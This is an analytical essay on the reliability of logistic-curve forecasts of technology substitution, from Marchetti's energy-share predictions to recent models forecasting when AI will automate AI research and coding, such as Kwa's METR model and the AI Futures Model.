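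Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, became the best-known critic of these forecasts. His main objection, which Devezas and colleagues quote, is that Marchetti wrongly thought nothing could influence the system. "After 1973, many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale," Smil wrote, and the shares of the different fuels stabilized. His list of causes included a worldwide revival of coal, the retreat of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a surprisingly efficient China, none of which a model with time as its only input can account for.

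*Energy Futures*, a review of one of Smil's books in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Smil considers all long-term energy forecasting a failure, not just forecasts based on logistic curves. Other methods also did poorly in the same years. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* describes a study of American forecasts from 1950 to 1980, most of which were too high and too confident. The forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to the oil embargoes. This partly excuses Marchetti and Nakicenovic, although they had claimed to have found a regularity that such shocks could not disturb.

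In *Technology substitution in the energy market*, Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff later compared the model with data from several countries and found that the data had strayed further from it in recent decades. Yet Devezas and colleagues report that the institute where Marchetti and Nakicenovic had worked did not mention the deviation in its later forecasts, and that Nakicenovic still described the competition among fuels as a regular process even after adding data up to the early 1990s.

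### Was a competitor missing?

Devezas and colleagues defended the model by arguing that Marchetti had overlooked energy efficiency as a competitor. A factory that needs more heat can burn more gas or insulate its furnace, so insulation competes with gas just as gas competes with coal.

To give efficiency a share, they calculated how much extra energy the world would have needed if economic output per unit of energy had stayed at its 1960 level. If output per unit of energy has since risen by a factor of 1.5, a fuel with 45% of the market counts as 30%, and the other 15 points go to efficiency. With the shares recalculated this way, fossil fuels decline after the 1970s while efficiency rises, and logistic curves fit again.

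This may well be a better description of what happened, but the forecast is still wrong. World output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. Dividing the actual shares by 1.45 puts oil at about 26%, almost exactly what Marchetti predicted. But gas drops to 17%, even further below the predicted 52%, and coal also comes to 17%, above the predicted 10%.

Devezas and colleagues also revised the model after the forecasts had failed. They added a competitor, suggested treating oil and gas as a single fuel because the pattern then looks more regular, and fitted their curves partly to official projections for the years up to 2020. Each choice is defensible. But a modeler who can redefine the competitors afterwards can make the curve fit many histories, so the good fit is weak evidence that the next forecast will succeed.

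A forecast for an AI lab could also leave out a competitor, namely work that nobody has to do any more. If better software makes a round of manual checks unnecessary, people do less, but AI's share of the remaining work need not rise.

### Tests on many technologies

One famous failure proves little about a method, and neither does one famous success. Several researchers have therefore scored large sets of forecasts.

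Forecasters have many growth curves to choose from. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 by forecasting telephone adoption in 15 countries and scoring each curve on the last 10 or 11 years of data. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, counted 29 models and sorted them into three classes according to when growth is fastest. They then simulated data from known models, found it easier to identify a plausible class of models than the best single one, and turned to combining the forecasts of several models. If a good fit can't reliably identify the right curve even in simulated data, a good fit to ten readings from an AI lab probably won't settle whether the curve is logistic.

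More elaborate curves can also do worse. Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998), in *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models*, tested eight models on 19 sets of sales data for new consumer goods. Simple models without an S-shape produced significantly better forecasts than the more flexible ones. But first purchases of groceries differ greatly from the replacement of one industrial process by another, and this result doesn't show that the S-shape itself is wrong.

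The largest of these tests, in Wagenvoort's thesis, uses 120 technologies, some measured as shares and others as amounts. It compares the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, whose shape lies between the other two. For each technology, Wagenvoort hid the later data and made forecasts from the points at which it had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its final level. Sixty-eight of the technologies had enough early data for a forecast from 5%.

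Forecasts from that point were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, in some cases as much as a century ahead. The in-between curve had smaller typical errors than the logistic, however far ahead the forecast looked. The Gompertz curve did slightly better at short range, but its forecasts were systematically too low. Wagenvoort's preferred version of the in-between curve takes about 14% longer to go from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%, while the logistic takes the same time for both. Fisher and Pry's assumption of symmetry was therefore slightly wrong on average, and would make the end of a takeover look closer than it is.

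Accuracy within a factor of two would be excellent for a forecast of the number of solar panels in the world in 2050. It is much less useful for a forecast of a share, since a forecast of 40% would count as accurate if the outcome were anywhere from 20% to 80%. The test is also easier than forecasting in real time. Wagenvoort could locate the 5% point only because the final level was already known, whereas someone forecasting at the time may not know whether a technology has covered 5% of its path or half of it.

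Wagenvoort then applied the method to two technologies that are still growing, so these forecasts can't be scored yet. Earlier S-curve forecasts had often underestimated renewable energy. Wagenvoort forecasts that wind power will grow from just over 2 petawatt-hours a year in 2024 to about 5 in 2050, with a 90% range of 4 to 17. Solar power grows from 1.9 to about 80 over the same period, with a range of 13 to 470. The solar range is so wide because solar growth has hardly begun to slow, and the data barely limit how high it could go. The central solar forecast is roughly equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and about ten times the typical figure in the scenarios collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

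Solar power also casts doubt on the advice to reuse the slope of earlier substitutions in the same system. Solar now supplies a little over 2% of the world's useful energy. If it spread at the century-long pace that Marchetti and Nakicenovic found for coal, oil and gas, it would supply only about 7% in 2050. Wagenvoort's forecast implies a far larger share, even if total energy use doubles. Manufacturers can add solar panels by the million, which may be why the old pace looks like a poor guide.

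Logistic curves should also be compared with expert judgment. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, with wide differences between fields. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) took a broader sample and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate with shorter horizons and with quantitative rather than qualitative methods.

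Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen, while quantitative methods came closest on the date. This matches the structure of the Fisher–Pry model, which assumes that the substitution will go to completion and calculates only when it will happen. Forecasts in the sample were as likely to be too early as too late. Those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for AI forecasting, though Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data.

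### The missing failures

Most of these tests leave out technologies that stalled. Wagenvoort required every series to have reached at least 80% of its estimated final level, and acknowledges that this could favor successful technologies. The requirement makes sense for studying the shape of a complete curve, but it means that the factor-of-two result applies to technologies that completed most of their growth. When a technology is at 5%, a forecaster can't know whether it will do so.

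Testing the logistic curve only on technologies that took over their markets can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 technologies each reach 5% of their markets, then 60 take over and 40 stall. The curve might predict the dates of the 60 very well, but a forecaster who had applied it to all 100 would have been wrong about 40. The real proportion is unknown, and it matters a great deal because the model assumes that every substitution finishes. Fisher and Pry's threshold of a few percent was supposed to exclude the failures, but nuclear power passed it in the 1970s and then stopped far short of dominating the world's energy supply.

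Counting cases can also overstate the evidence. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's roughly 300 fits came from 60 data sets, and many describe the same few fuels in neighboring countries, or the same country with and without wood. The oil shock hit all of these at once, so they could fail together. Wagenvoort removed closely correlated series for this reason, and the remaining 120 are better evidence than the earlier 300.

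### What the successes had in common

Cars and horses did the same job, so a buyer who got a car could usually do without the horse. Oil and natural gas compete less directly. Oil mostly powers vehicles and gas mostly provides heat, so once gas had taken the heating market, it could not easily take oil's main market too. This probably explains part of the failed forecast. In an AI lab, writing a training script looks like the case of cars and horses. Research as a whole may be more like oil and gas, if agents take over coding quickly and then find little other work they can do well.

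Forecasts also benefit from a stable measure, even if it is inexact. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspected that the figures for firewood were partly invented, because they were too smooth, but leaving wood out changed the other fuels' shares by no more than a few percent of the market. A change in what people were counting could have done much more harm than bad data on this small, declining fuel.

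Policy shocks are harder to assess, since many made no lasting difference and the model gives forecasters no way to identify those in advance. French energy shares returned to trend after the Second World War despite five years of occupation. American oil use rose above its trend in the 1920s and was back on it by 1940. When strict safety rules apparently cut output from American underground coal mines, extrapolating from the latest figures implied that underground mining would disappear by 1980. Marchetti and Nakicenovic rightly dismissed that drop as temporary, but they were wrong to make the same judgment about the oil shock.

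### Machines in place of workers

Nearly all of these cases involve one machine, material or fuel replacing another. The closest precedent for AI taking over human work is in the American coal industry. Marchetti and Nakicenovic followed the share of coal produced by each mining method and fitted the same kind of curves as they had for fuels. One category was coal that miners cut by hand or blasted loose without cutting it first. Competing methods included cutting machines and, later, continuous and longwall machines.

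Even here the measure was tons of coal. Miners still had to run and repair the cutting machines, so a mine's output could become almost entirely machine-cut while people continued to work there full time. The horse is a closer match in one way, since it supplied labor and was replaced. But the horses that cars replaced on the roads didn't move on to work that cars couldn't do, as researchers in AI labs can when AI takes over some of their work. A curve fitted to AI's share of the code therefore won't show how much of their time researchers still spend working.

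## How early in a transition can the curve be pinned down?

Forecasts of a takeover are most useful early, while AI's share is still small. At that stage the curve is almost exponential, so the readings contain almost no information about the ceiling F. Long before the midpoint t₀, the share is approximately

f ≈ F exp(k(t − t₀))

If we double F and move t₀ later by (ln 2)/k, the right side does not change. The early share doubles every (ln 2)/k, so a ceiling twice as high with a midpoint one doubling time later fits the early data equally well.

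Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited exact data would single out one value. The ceiling is identifiable in this sense, but that helps little in practice. In a worked example, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits a logistic growth model to data from the early and middle parts of the curve, and the confidence region for the ceiling is extremely wide.

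### One series, three ceilings

Suppose a lab measures AI's share of its research tasks every three months for a year, starting at month 0, and gets 2.0%, 2.9%, 4.2%, 6.0% and 8.5%. We can fit a logistic curve to these readings with a ceiling of 50%, 80% or 100%. All three curves pass within 0.05 percentage points of every reading, but they imply different futures:

| Ceiling | Midpoint (half the ceiling) | 90% of the ceiling | Share at month 18 | Share at month 24 | Share at month 36 |
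|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | month 24 | month 41 | 15.6% | 25% | 42% |
| 80% | month 29 | month 46 | 16.3% | 28% | 58% |
| 100% | month 31 | month 48 | 16.6% | 30% | 66% |

The lowest ceiling gives the earliest end date because the share doesn't have to rise as far. A forecaster who sets the ceiling too low will therefore expect the takeover to be smaller and to end sooner than it really will.

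Six months after the last reading, the three forecasts are still within one percentage point of each other, and few labs could measure their work precisely enough to tell them apart. The lab would probably have to wait until the third year to learn which curve it was on.

### How large are the errors?

Simulations can measure the problem because the researcher knows the true curve. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) generated 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling. The program found no solution when the points covered only the stretch below 12% of the ceiling, or when they extended to the midpoint. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. This was a harsh test, since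 an error of 5 percentage points is much larger than a share of 1%. But generating more points on the same early stretch didn't fix the failed fits.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, studied the errors more systematically. They added random deviations to data generated from known S-curves, then checked how well fitted curves recovered the originals. They made about 35,000 fits, varying the size of the deviations and the portion of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis also put the confidence level for this result at 90% in *Prediction* (1992), but at 95% in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007).

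Even halfway through a transition, the fitted ceiling has an error of 20%, which is large for a share. A fitted ceiling of 80% could mean a true ceiling anywhere from about 64%, which leaves people about a third of the work, to 96%, which leaves them almost none.

The error shrinks as more of the curve becomes visible. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies Debecker and Modis's tables to American crude oil produced by traditional methods, where the data cover 85% of the curve. The margin of error is then only 2.8% either way for the ceiling and three months for the midpoint.

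Early estimates also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis warns that all fitting programs have this bias and that noisy data make it worse. To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. This leaves a lot to judgment, and a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18% too low ten years later.

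Wagenvoort measured the same bias in simulations with 50 yearly readings. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true value. The bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. But the slope estimates were nearly right even with early data. At the 5% stage, the true midpoint was 10 years away and the median estimate was 7 years.

Wagenvoort also corrected for the bias by simulating similar series, measuring how far their fitted ceilings fell short of the true ones, and scaling up the original estimate accordingly. In the simulations this brought the median close to the truth, but the middle half of the corrected estimates still ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. A fitted curve that levels off at 30% or 40% in a lab's early figures is therefore weak evidence that AI's share will stop there.

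### The turning point of an epidemic

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in the spring of 2020, when governments wanted to know when COVID-19 cases would peak. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spanish data up to March 29, two weeks into a national lockdown. In the model, healthy people move in and out of confinement, and those outside can catch the disease. The model fitted the past data well, but the 95% range of its forecasts ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all.

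Cases peaked around April 18. This doesn't prove that the estimate of 26% was wrong, because Spain closed nonessential businesses on March 30, which may have changed the outcome. Data up to March 29 could not have reflected the closure.

Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free synthetic data and still got a wide range of possible futures. Adding data points did not always narrow that range. Even three weeks after the real peak, their estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

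Castro and colleagues' warning about slowdowns in epidemics also applies to AI's share of research work, even though a lockdown can make cases fall and AI's share will probably not shrink much once agents do the work well. In their model, a lockdown that is too weak slows the growth of cases for a while, but then cases grow exponentially again at a lower rate than before. A shortage of chips or a new security rule could also slow the spread of AI agents in a lab for several months, and a curve fitted during that time would level off at a ceiling that doesn't exist.

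### Fixing the ceiling at 100%

Fisher and Pry assume that every substitution goes to completion, which avoids the problem by leaving only the slope and midpoint to estimate. If each reading in the invented series had an independent error of about 10%, the 95% margin would be about four months either way on the midpoint and seven months on the date when AI reaches 90%. A year of data would then be enough for a useful forecast.

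But most of this precision comes from assuming that people will keep no tasks for themselves and that the slope measured while AI took over the first 8.5% of tasks will hold for the rest. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* that choosing a ceiling from outside the data does not solve the main difficulty, which is that early observations do not show what will govern later growth.

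Assuming the wrong ceiling causes larger errors the further ahead one forecasts. If the true ceiling in the invented series is 80%, a forecaster who assumes 100% will be wrong by about one percentage point at month 24 and eight points at month 36, and will predict a date for reaching 90%, which never happens. Assuming 100% is therefore fairly harmless in a forecast for the next year. It is also safer when the total covers a narrow kind of work, such as routine training scripts.

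### Errors that last for months

Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when errors persist from one reading to the next, as they probably do in a lab's figures. If a survey counts code as AI's work even when people rewrote it heavily, the same error will recur every month until someone changes the question. Enthusiasm for a new model may also keep AI's share of the work above its trend for a while.

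Suppose a lab has 12 monthly readings and the correlation between one month's error and the next is 0.7. The usual formula then understates the uncertainty in the slope by a factor of about 2.2. Readings with correlated errors contain less information than independent readings. They also tend to lie close to a line that differs from the true trend, so the scatter around the fitted line is too small and the formula underestimates the error.

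An error that never changes is even harder to notice. If the lab always overstates the odds by a third, every logit is too high by 0.29 and the fitted line stays straight. At the slope of the invented series, this would make the estimated midpoint more than two months too early, and no confidence interval would reflect the error. Wagenvoort's simulations of early fits used independent errors, so a real series of the same length may give an even less reliable estimate of the ceiling.

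### Using other transitions

If the data can't determine the ceiling, a forecaster can bring in other evidence through a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data and then updated with it. Suppose we give each of the three ceilings in the invented series a probability of one third. The three curves fit about equally well, so with any realistic measurement error the readings leave these probabilities almost unchanged. The average forecast for month 36 is 55%, with one chance in three that AI's share never passes half.

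The choice of earlier cases therefore matters a lot. Wagenvoort draws priors from 120 past technologies and widens the forecast range by an amount that depends on how far the new technology has spread. Jakhmola and colleagues use the countries that adopted wind and solar power first to forecast growth in the rest of the world. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a machine-learning model on them to infer global growth from incomplete national records. They discard data from before a technology takes off in a country, typically at around 1% of its electricity, because earlier growth is too erratic to be informative. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, likewise warns that curve fitting is especially prone to overconfidence at this stage.

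No lab has finished handing over its research to AI, so forecasters can't use an early adopter's ceiling to estimate the ceiling for other labs. They could base a prior on older substitutions of one furnace or fuel for another, but those ran at such different speeds that the prior would be very wide.

Combining several models, as Meade and Islam did, also avoids relying on one curve. It helps most when the models make different mistakes. An average of logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves that all have a ceiling of 100% will still be wrong if AI's share stops at 60%.

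### Testing on held-back data

A forecaster can also backtest a curve before relying on it, by holding back the latest readings. Jakhmola and colleagues did this with data up to 2015, forecasting shares of the world's electricity in 2023:

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Logistic fit | Exponential fit | Jakhmola and colleagues' model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 5% | 13% | 7.8% | 7% |
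| Solar | 1.5% | 12% | 4.8% | 5.3% |

The logistic forecasts were too low and the exponential ones too high, although both came from the same data. For solar, the logistic curve gave less than a third of the actual share.

Such a test is informative only if the held-back period is long enough for the candidate curves to diverge. In the invented series, fitting the first three readings and checking the last two would show whether the slope was steady, but it would not help in choosing a ceiling, because all three curves would predict the last two readings well.

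### When does an end date mean anything?

Several studies suggest waiting until the curve has passed its midpoint. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the steepest point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, reports that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

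A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell directly when the share has passed half of it. But the gain per period, in percentage points, is largest at the midpoint and shrinks after it. A practical rule is to give a separate end date for each plausible ceiling, rather than a single date, until the gain has clearly been shrinking for several readings without an obvious temporary cause and new readings no longer change the fitted ceiling.

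This rule leaves little warning. If the invented lab's true ceiling is 100%, its quarterly gain peaks in the three months ending at month 33 and is smaller in the next two quarters. A forecaster could not reasonably announce an end date until about month 39, when AI would already be doing 74% of the tasks and would be nine months from 90%.

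## Which forecasts of AI research automation already use a logistic curve?

Two well-known forecasts use a logistic curve. Thomas Kwa applies one to all of AI R&D in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, applies one only to coding.

In both curves, AI's share rises with the logarithm of effective compute rather than with time, so forecasters must also forecast how fast effective compute will grow to get a date. That second forecast adds its own errors, but it lets the predicted date change with events. If a chip shortage slows the growth of effective compute, the date moves later, which would not happen with a curve plotted against time.

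### From compute to tasks

Both models build on work by Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do.

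Davidson estimated how long the transition would take by dividing the increase in effective compute it required by the rate at which effective compute grows. The best guess for the required increase was 10,000-fold, though anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold seemed plausible. If effective compute grew about tenfold every two years, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI speeds up research during the transition and all the inputs are uncertain, gave a median of about three years, or 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware R&D.

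Davidson did not commit to a logistic curve between the two levels. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post about a draft of the report, mentions only interpolating between them. But Davidson already had the main idea that each share of tasks corresponds to some amount of effective compute.

Dates from such a model depend heavily on the compute forecast. Davidson's original settings gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

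### Kwa's two equations

Kwa wanted something simpler than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of them, which describes how the time horizon will grow, could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's replacement has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(ln(C × S) − ln E_hac))

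Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much more a lab gets out of the same chips because of better algorithms. C is compute, so C × S is effective compute. L is human labor, and f is the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI has automated.

The first equation describes how fast software improves. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI takes over half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The equation therefore divides L by 1 − f. Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law, where the rest of a job limits the overall speed once one part becomes almost instant. The equation leaves out AI labor because Kwa assumes that automated tasks never delay the others.

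The exponents α and ζ allow for diminishing returns, since doubling the number of people or chips usually produces less than twice the progress. The last term makes software harder to improve as it gets better. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, its percentage growth rate halves unless research effort increases.

The second equation is the logistic curve. The symbol σ stands for the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. Taking the logit of both sides gives

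ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S/E_hac)

This is Fisher and Pry's straight line with the logarithm of effective compute in place of time. The slope v is the "automation velocity". Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) raises AI's share from 50% to 73%, so a low v means slow automation. If we measure each task's difficulty by the logarithm of the effective compute that AI needs to do it, 1/v is the spread of difficulties, s, in the earlier formula k = r/s.

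Kwa's share, f, is closest to the share of working time that AI replaces. In the invented lab with ten researchers, AI replaced 37.5% of the hours, so Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1/(1 − 0.375), or 1.6. This matches the earlier result for no substitution between tasks. Kwa describes f both as the fraction of tasks that AI could automate and as the fraction it has automated. These are equal only if labs automate tasks as soon as AI can do them.

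### Eight parameters and a date

| Parameter | What it describes | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Pace of software progress | 5x a year |
| 1/v | Slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | Starting share, which determines E_hac | 25% to 50% |
| α/(α + ζ) | Labor's part of the returns to research inputs | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | Combined returns to labor and compute | 0.8 to 1 |
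| β | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | Human labor | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly: 2x a year in 2030, falling to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses", based on other forecasting models and asking around. The simulation draws each uncertain value independently from a triangular distribution, which makes values near the peak more likely than those at the ends.

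The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032, although another passage in the note gives mid-2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its current level by 2035.

In the revised note, METR lists two deliberately conservative assumptions, that AI never automates 100% of the work and that extra effort on one task cannot make up for too little on another. An earlier version listed a third, that capabilities would not grow superexponentially. But some of Kwa's other choices make the predicted date earlier. Labor and compute can replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, and people never have to wait for AI to finish its part.

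Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random. The results depend most on 1/v and β. A β of 0.9 gives a median date of 2034, while a 1/v above 3.6 moves it to 2036. At 3.6, effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise AI's share from 50% to 73%. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. That seems slightly too strong, because a 1/v above 3.6 is within Kwa's own range and would be enough on its own.

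The split between labor and compute matters surprisingly little. Automation is rapidly adding labor and chip purchases are rapidly adding compute, so progress continues whichever is more important.

### How long is the takeover?

To compare this model with the earlier substitutions, we need to convert effective compute into years. Software efficiency grows 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x. Its natural logarithm therefore rises by ln 13, or about 2.56, each year. Multiplying by v gives the slope of the logit over time:

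k = 2.56/(1/v)

The takeover time, from 10% to 90%, is 4.39/k as before.

| 1/v | Rise in effective compute from 10% to 90% | k per year | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Kwa's lowest) | about 730-fold | 1.71 | 2.6 years |
| 2.1 | about 10,000-fold | 1.22 | 3.6 years |
| 2.85 (middle of the range) | about 270,000-fold | 0.90 | 4.9 years |
| 4.2 (Kwa's highest) | about 100-million-fold | 0.61 | 7.2 years |

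Kwa cites a colleague, David Rein, who would start the range at 2.1, which rules out takeover times shorter than 3.6 years. Even with its slowest assumptions about automation, the model implies that AI will take over AI R&D in 7.2 years, which is faster than any of Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions, the quickest of which took about eight years.

These conversions assume that effective compute keeps growing 13x a year. If it grew 3.6x a year instead, its logarithm would rise half as fast and every takeover time would double. In the full model, growth does slow down. With each uncertain parameter in the middle of its range, the two equations give roughly these dates:

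| AI's share of AI R&D tasks | Growth stays at 13x a year | Full equations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| 90% | start of 2029 | early 2029 |
| 99% | autumn 2031 | around the start of 2033 |

The curves barely differ up to 90%. After that, compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly, while software keeps getting harder to improve. The forecast therefore puts 99% in late 2032, nearly four years after 90%. A lab at 90% would already have ten times as many people for each remaining task, so the date of 99% may not be the most important one.

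An error in measuring software progress doesn't necessarily affect the conversion. If forecasters estimated v from past automation and overstated the growth of effective compute, their v would be too low by the same factor, and the two errors would cancel as long as growth stayed steady. In Kwa's model they don't cancel, because the growth rate and v are separate guesses, which Kwa names as the main uncertainties in the forecast.

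### Why would automation be logistic in compute?

Kwa gives two reasons for using a logistic curve. First, it is convenient, because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Second, Kwa expects that once AI does more than half of the research, each further unit of capability will automate a constant fraction of the remaining labor, which is how a logistic curve behaves near the top. For example, if one increase in capability takes AI from 90% to 95% of the research, the next increase of the same size should take it to about 97.5%.

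A Gompertz curve also closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap as it nears 100%, so Kwa's intuition is no reason to prefer the logistic. The Gompertz curve would reach 90% later, though, because its second half is slower.

The assumption of a constant fraction would also fail if the tasks that need research taste formed a separate, harder group, so that AI's share rose in two waves. Kwa's model does not separate research taste from coding. Kwa sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and ignores the later kind.

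### A ceiling of 105%

The AI Futures Model separates coding from the rest of AI research. In its first stage, AI takes over coding until an Automated Coder can replace a project's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and AI can do all of AI R&D. The third stage covers AI's progress from there to superintelligence. The logistic curve applies only to coding, so people still have research to do when it reaches its end point.

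This curve levels off at 105%. A share above 100% has no meaning, but the extra five points are there so that the curve crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, it would approach full automation but never reach it. In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project argues that a 100% ceiling is unrealistic because it would mean people always remain better at some important coding tasks. Kwa finds the number 105 somewhat arbitrary.

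Five percentage points matter so much because the speed-up depends on how much work is left for people. In Kwa's formula, research labor becomes 20 times as effective when AI does 95% of the tasks, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99% puts five times as many people on each remaining task, even though the change looks small on a chart of shares. At 100% the formula has no limit, and only the speed of the AI systems holds back coding.

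The following comparison uses Kwa's formula, which is simpler than the one in the AI Futures Model. Suppose AI now makes a lab's coders twice as fast, the gain beyond 1 doubles in five months at the current pace, and effective compute grows steadily. All the curves in the table match these starting conditions:

| Ceiling | AI's share of coding after one year | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
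| 95% | 82% | Never, and the speed-up stays below 20 |
| 100% | 84% | Never, but the speed-up grows without limit |
| 101% | 84% | After 34 months |
| 105% | 86% | After 23 months |
| 110% | 87% | After 20 months |

After a year, the five curves are within five percentage points of each other, too close for any lab to choose among them from such data. Yet only some of them imply that people will still be needed. The date of full automation is therefore much less certain than the date of 80% automation. Even if AI will eventually do all coding, setting the curve's ceiling at 101% instead of 105% delays full automation by almost a year.

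In the December 2025 version, the ceiling affected that date less. The project extrapolated time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then made the logistic reach 100% at that amount. The curve mainly determined how much AI would speed up research before then.

### A logistic hidden in a simpler forecast

The summer update gives the curve a larger role. It adds two ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. The project's forecasters put the most weight on the uplift method, which they first explain with a three-parameter model. The parameters are today's uplift, the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder would exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, set these to 2, five months and 20.

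Under Kwa's assumptions, this is the same as a logistic curve for AI's share of coding. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is that share, then uplift minus 1 is f/(1 − f), which is the odds. Odds that double every five months give a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 1.66 per year and a takeover time of 2.6 years. That takeover time matches the fast end of Kwa's range, though it covers only coding, which many people expect AI to take over before the rest of research. AI's share is 50% at an uplift of 2 and 95% at an uplift of 20, and going from one to the other takes a little over four doublings of the odds, or 21 months.

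At 95%, people would still do a twentieth of the coding work. The project defines an Automated Coder as AI for which a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader of the update objected that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that AI could do the work without people. This is a good objection to the simple version. The full model avoids it by setting the ceiling above 100%, but that assumes AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

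### Guesses, revisions and tests

Kwa takes the agreement between the two models as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions don't depend on its extra detail. The agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because Kwa took the simpler model's main structure from the AI Futures Model and some of its parameter values from other forecasts. Both models could therefore share the same mistake. In particular, both assume that automation is logistic in the logarithm of effective compute.

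One of the AI Futures Model's authors thought Kwa's model "implausibly confident" that automation would reach 99% before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also adjust their own model's results. In the summer update, one of them cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. The project's forecasts assume companies move as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for a government or lab deciding to slow down.

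The same author doubted that measurements of uplift would narrow the forecasts much. Kwa replied with an example in which AI had automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The second figure matches the uplift of 1.6 then shown on the AI Futures Model's website. The logit would have risen by at least 0.876 in that year, which implies a takeover time of five years or less. Kwa considered this evidence against the slowest forecasts.

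This is a Fisher–Pry line through two guessed points. The other author then noted that the website's figure should have been 1.8. That correction raises the share at the start of 2026 from 37.5% to 44% and cuts the longest possible takeover time from 5 years to 3.8. Because such a small change in a guess moves the result by more than a year, uplift will have to be measured much better before it can be used to determine the slope.

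Kwa thought most of the remaining uncertainty was in the automation curve, because later tasks might be harder to automate than early ones. A reader who added more bottlenecks to Kwa's model found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years, while the shape of the curve and the growth of compute seemed to matter more.

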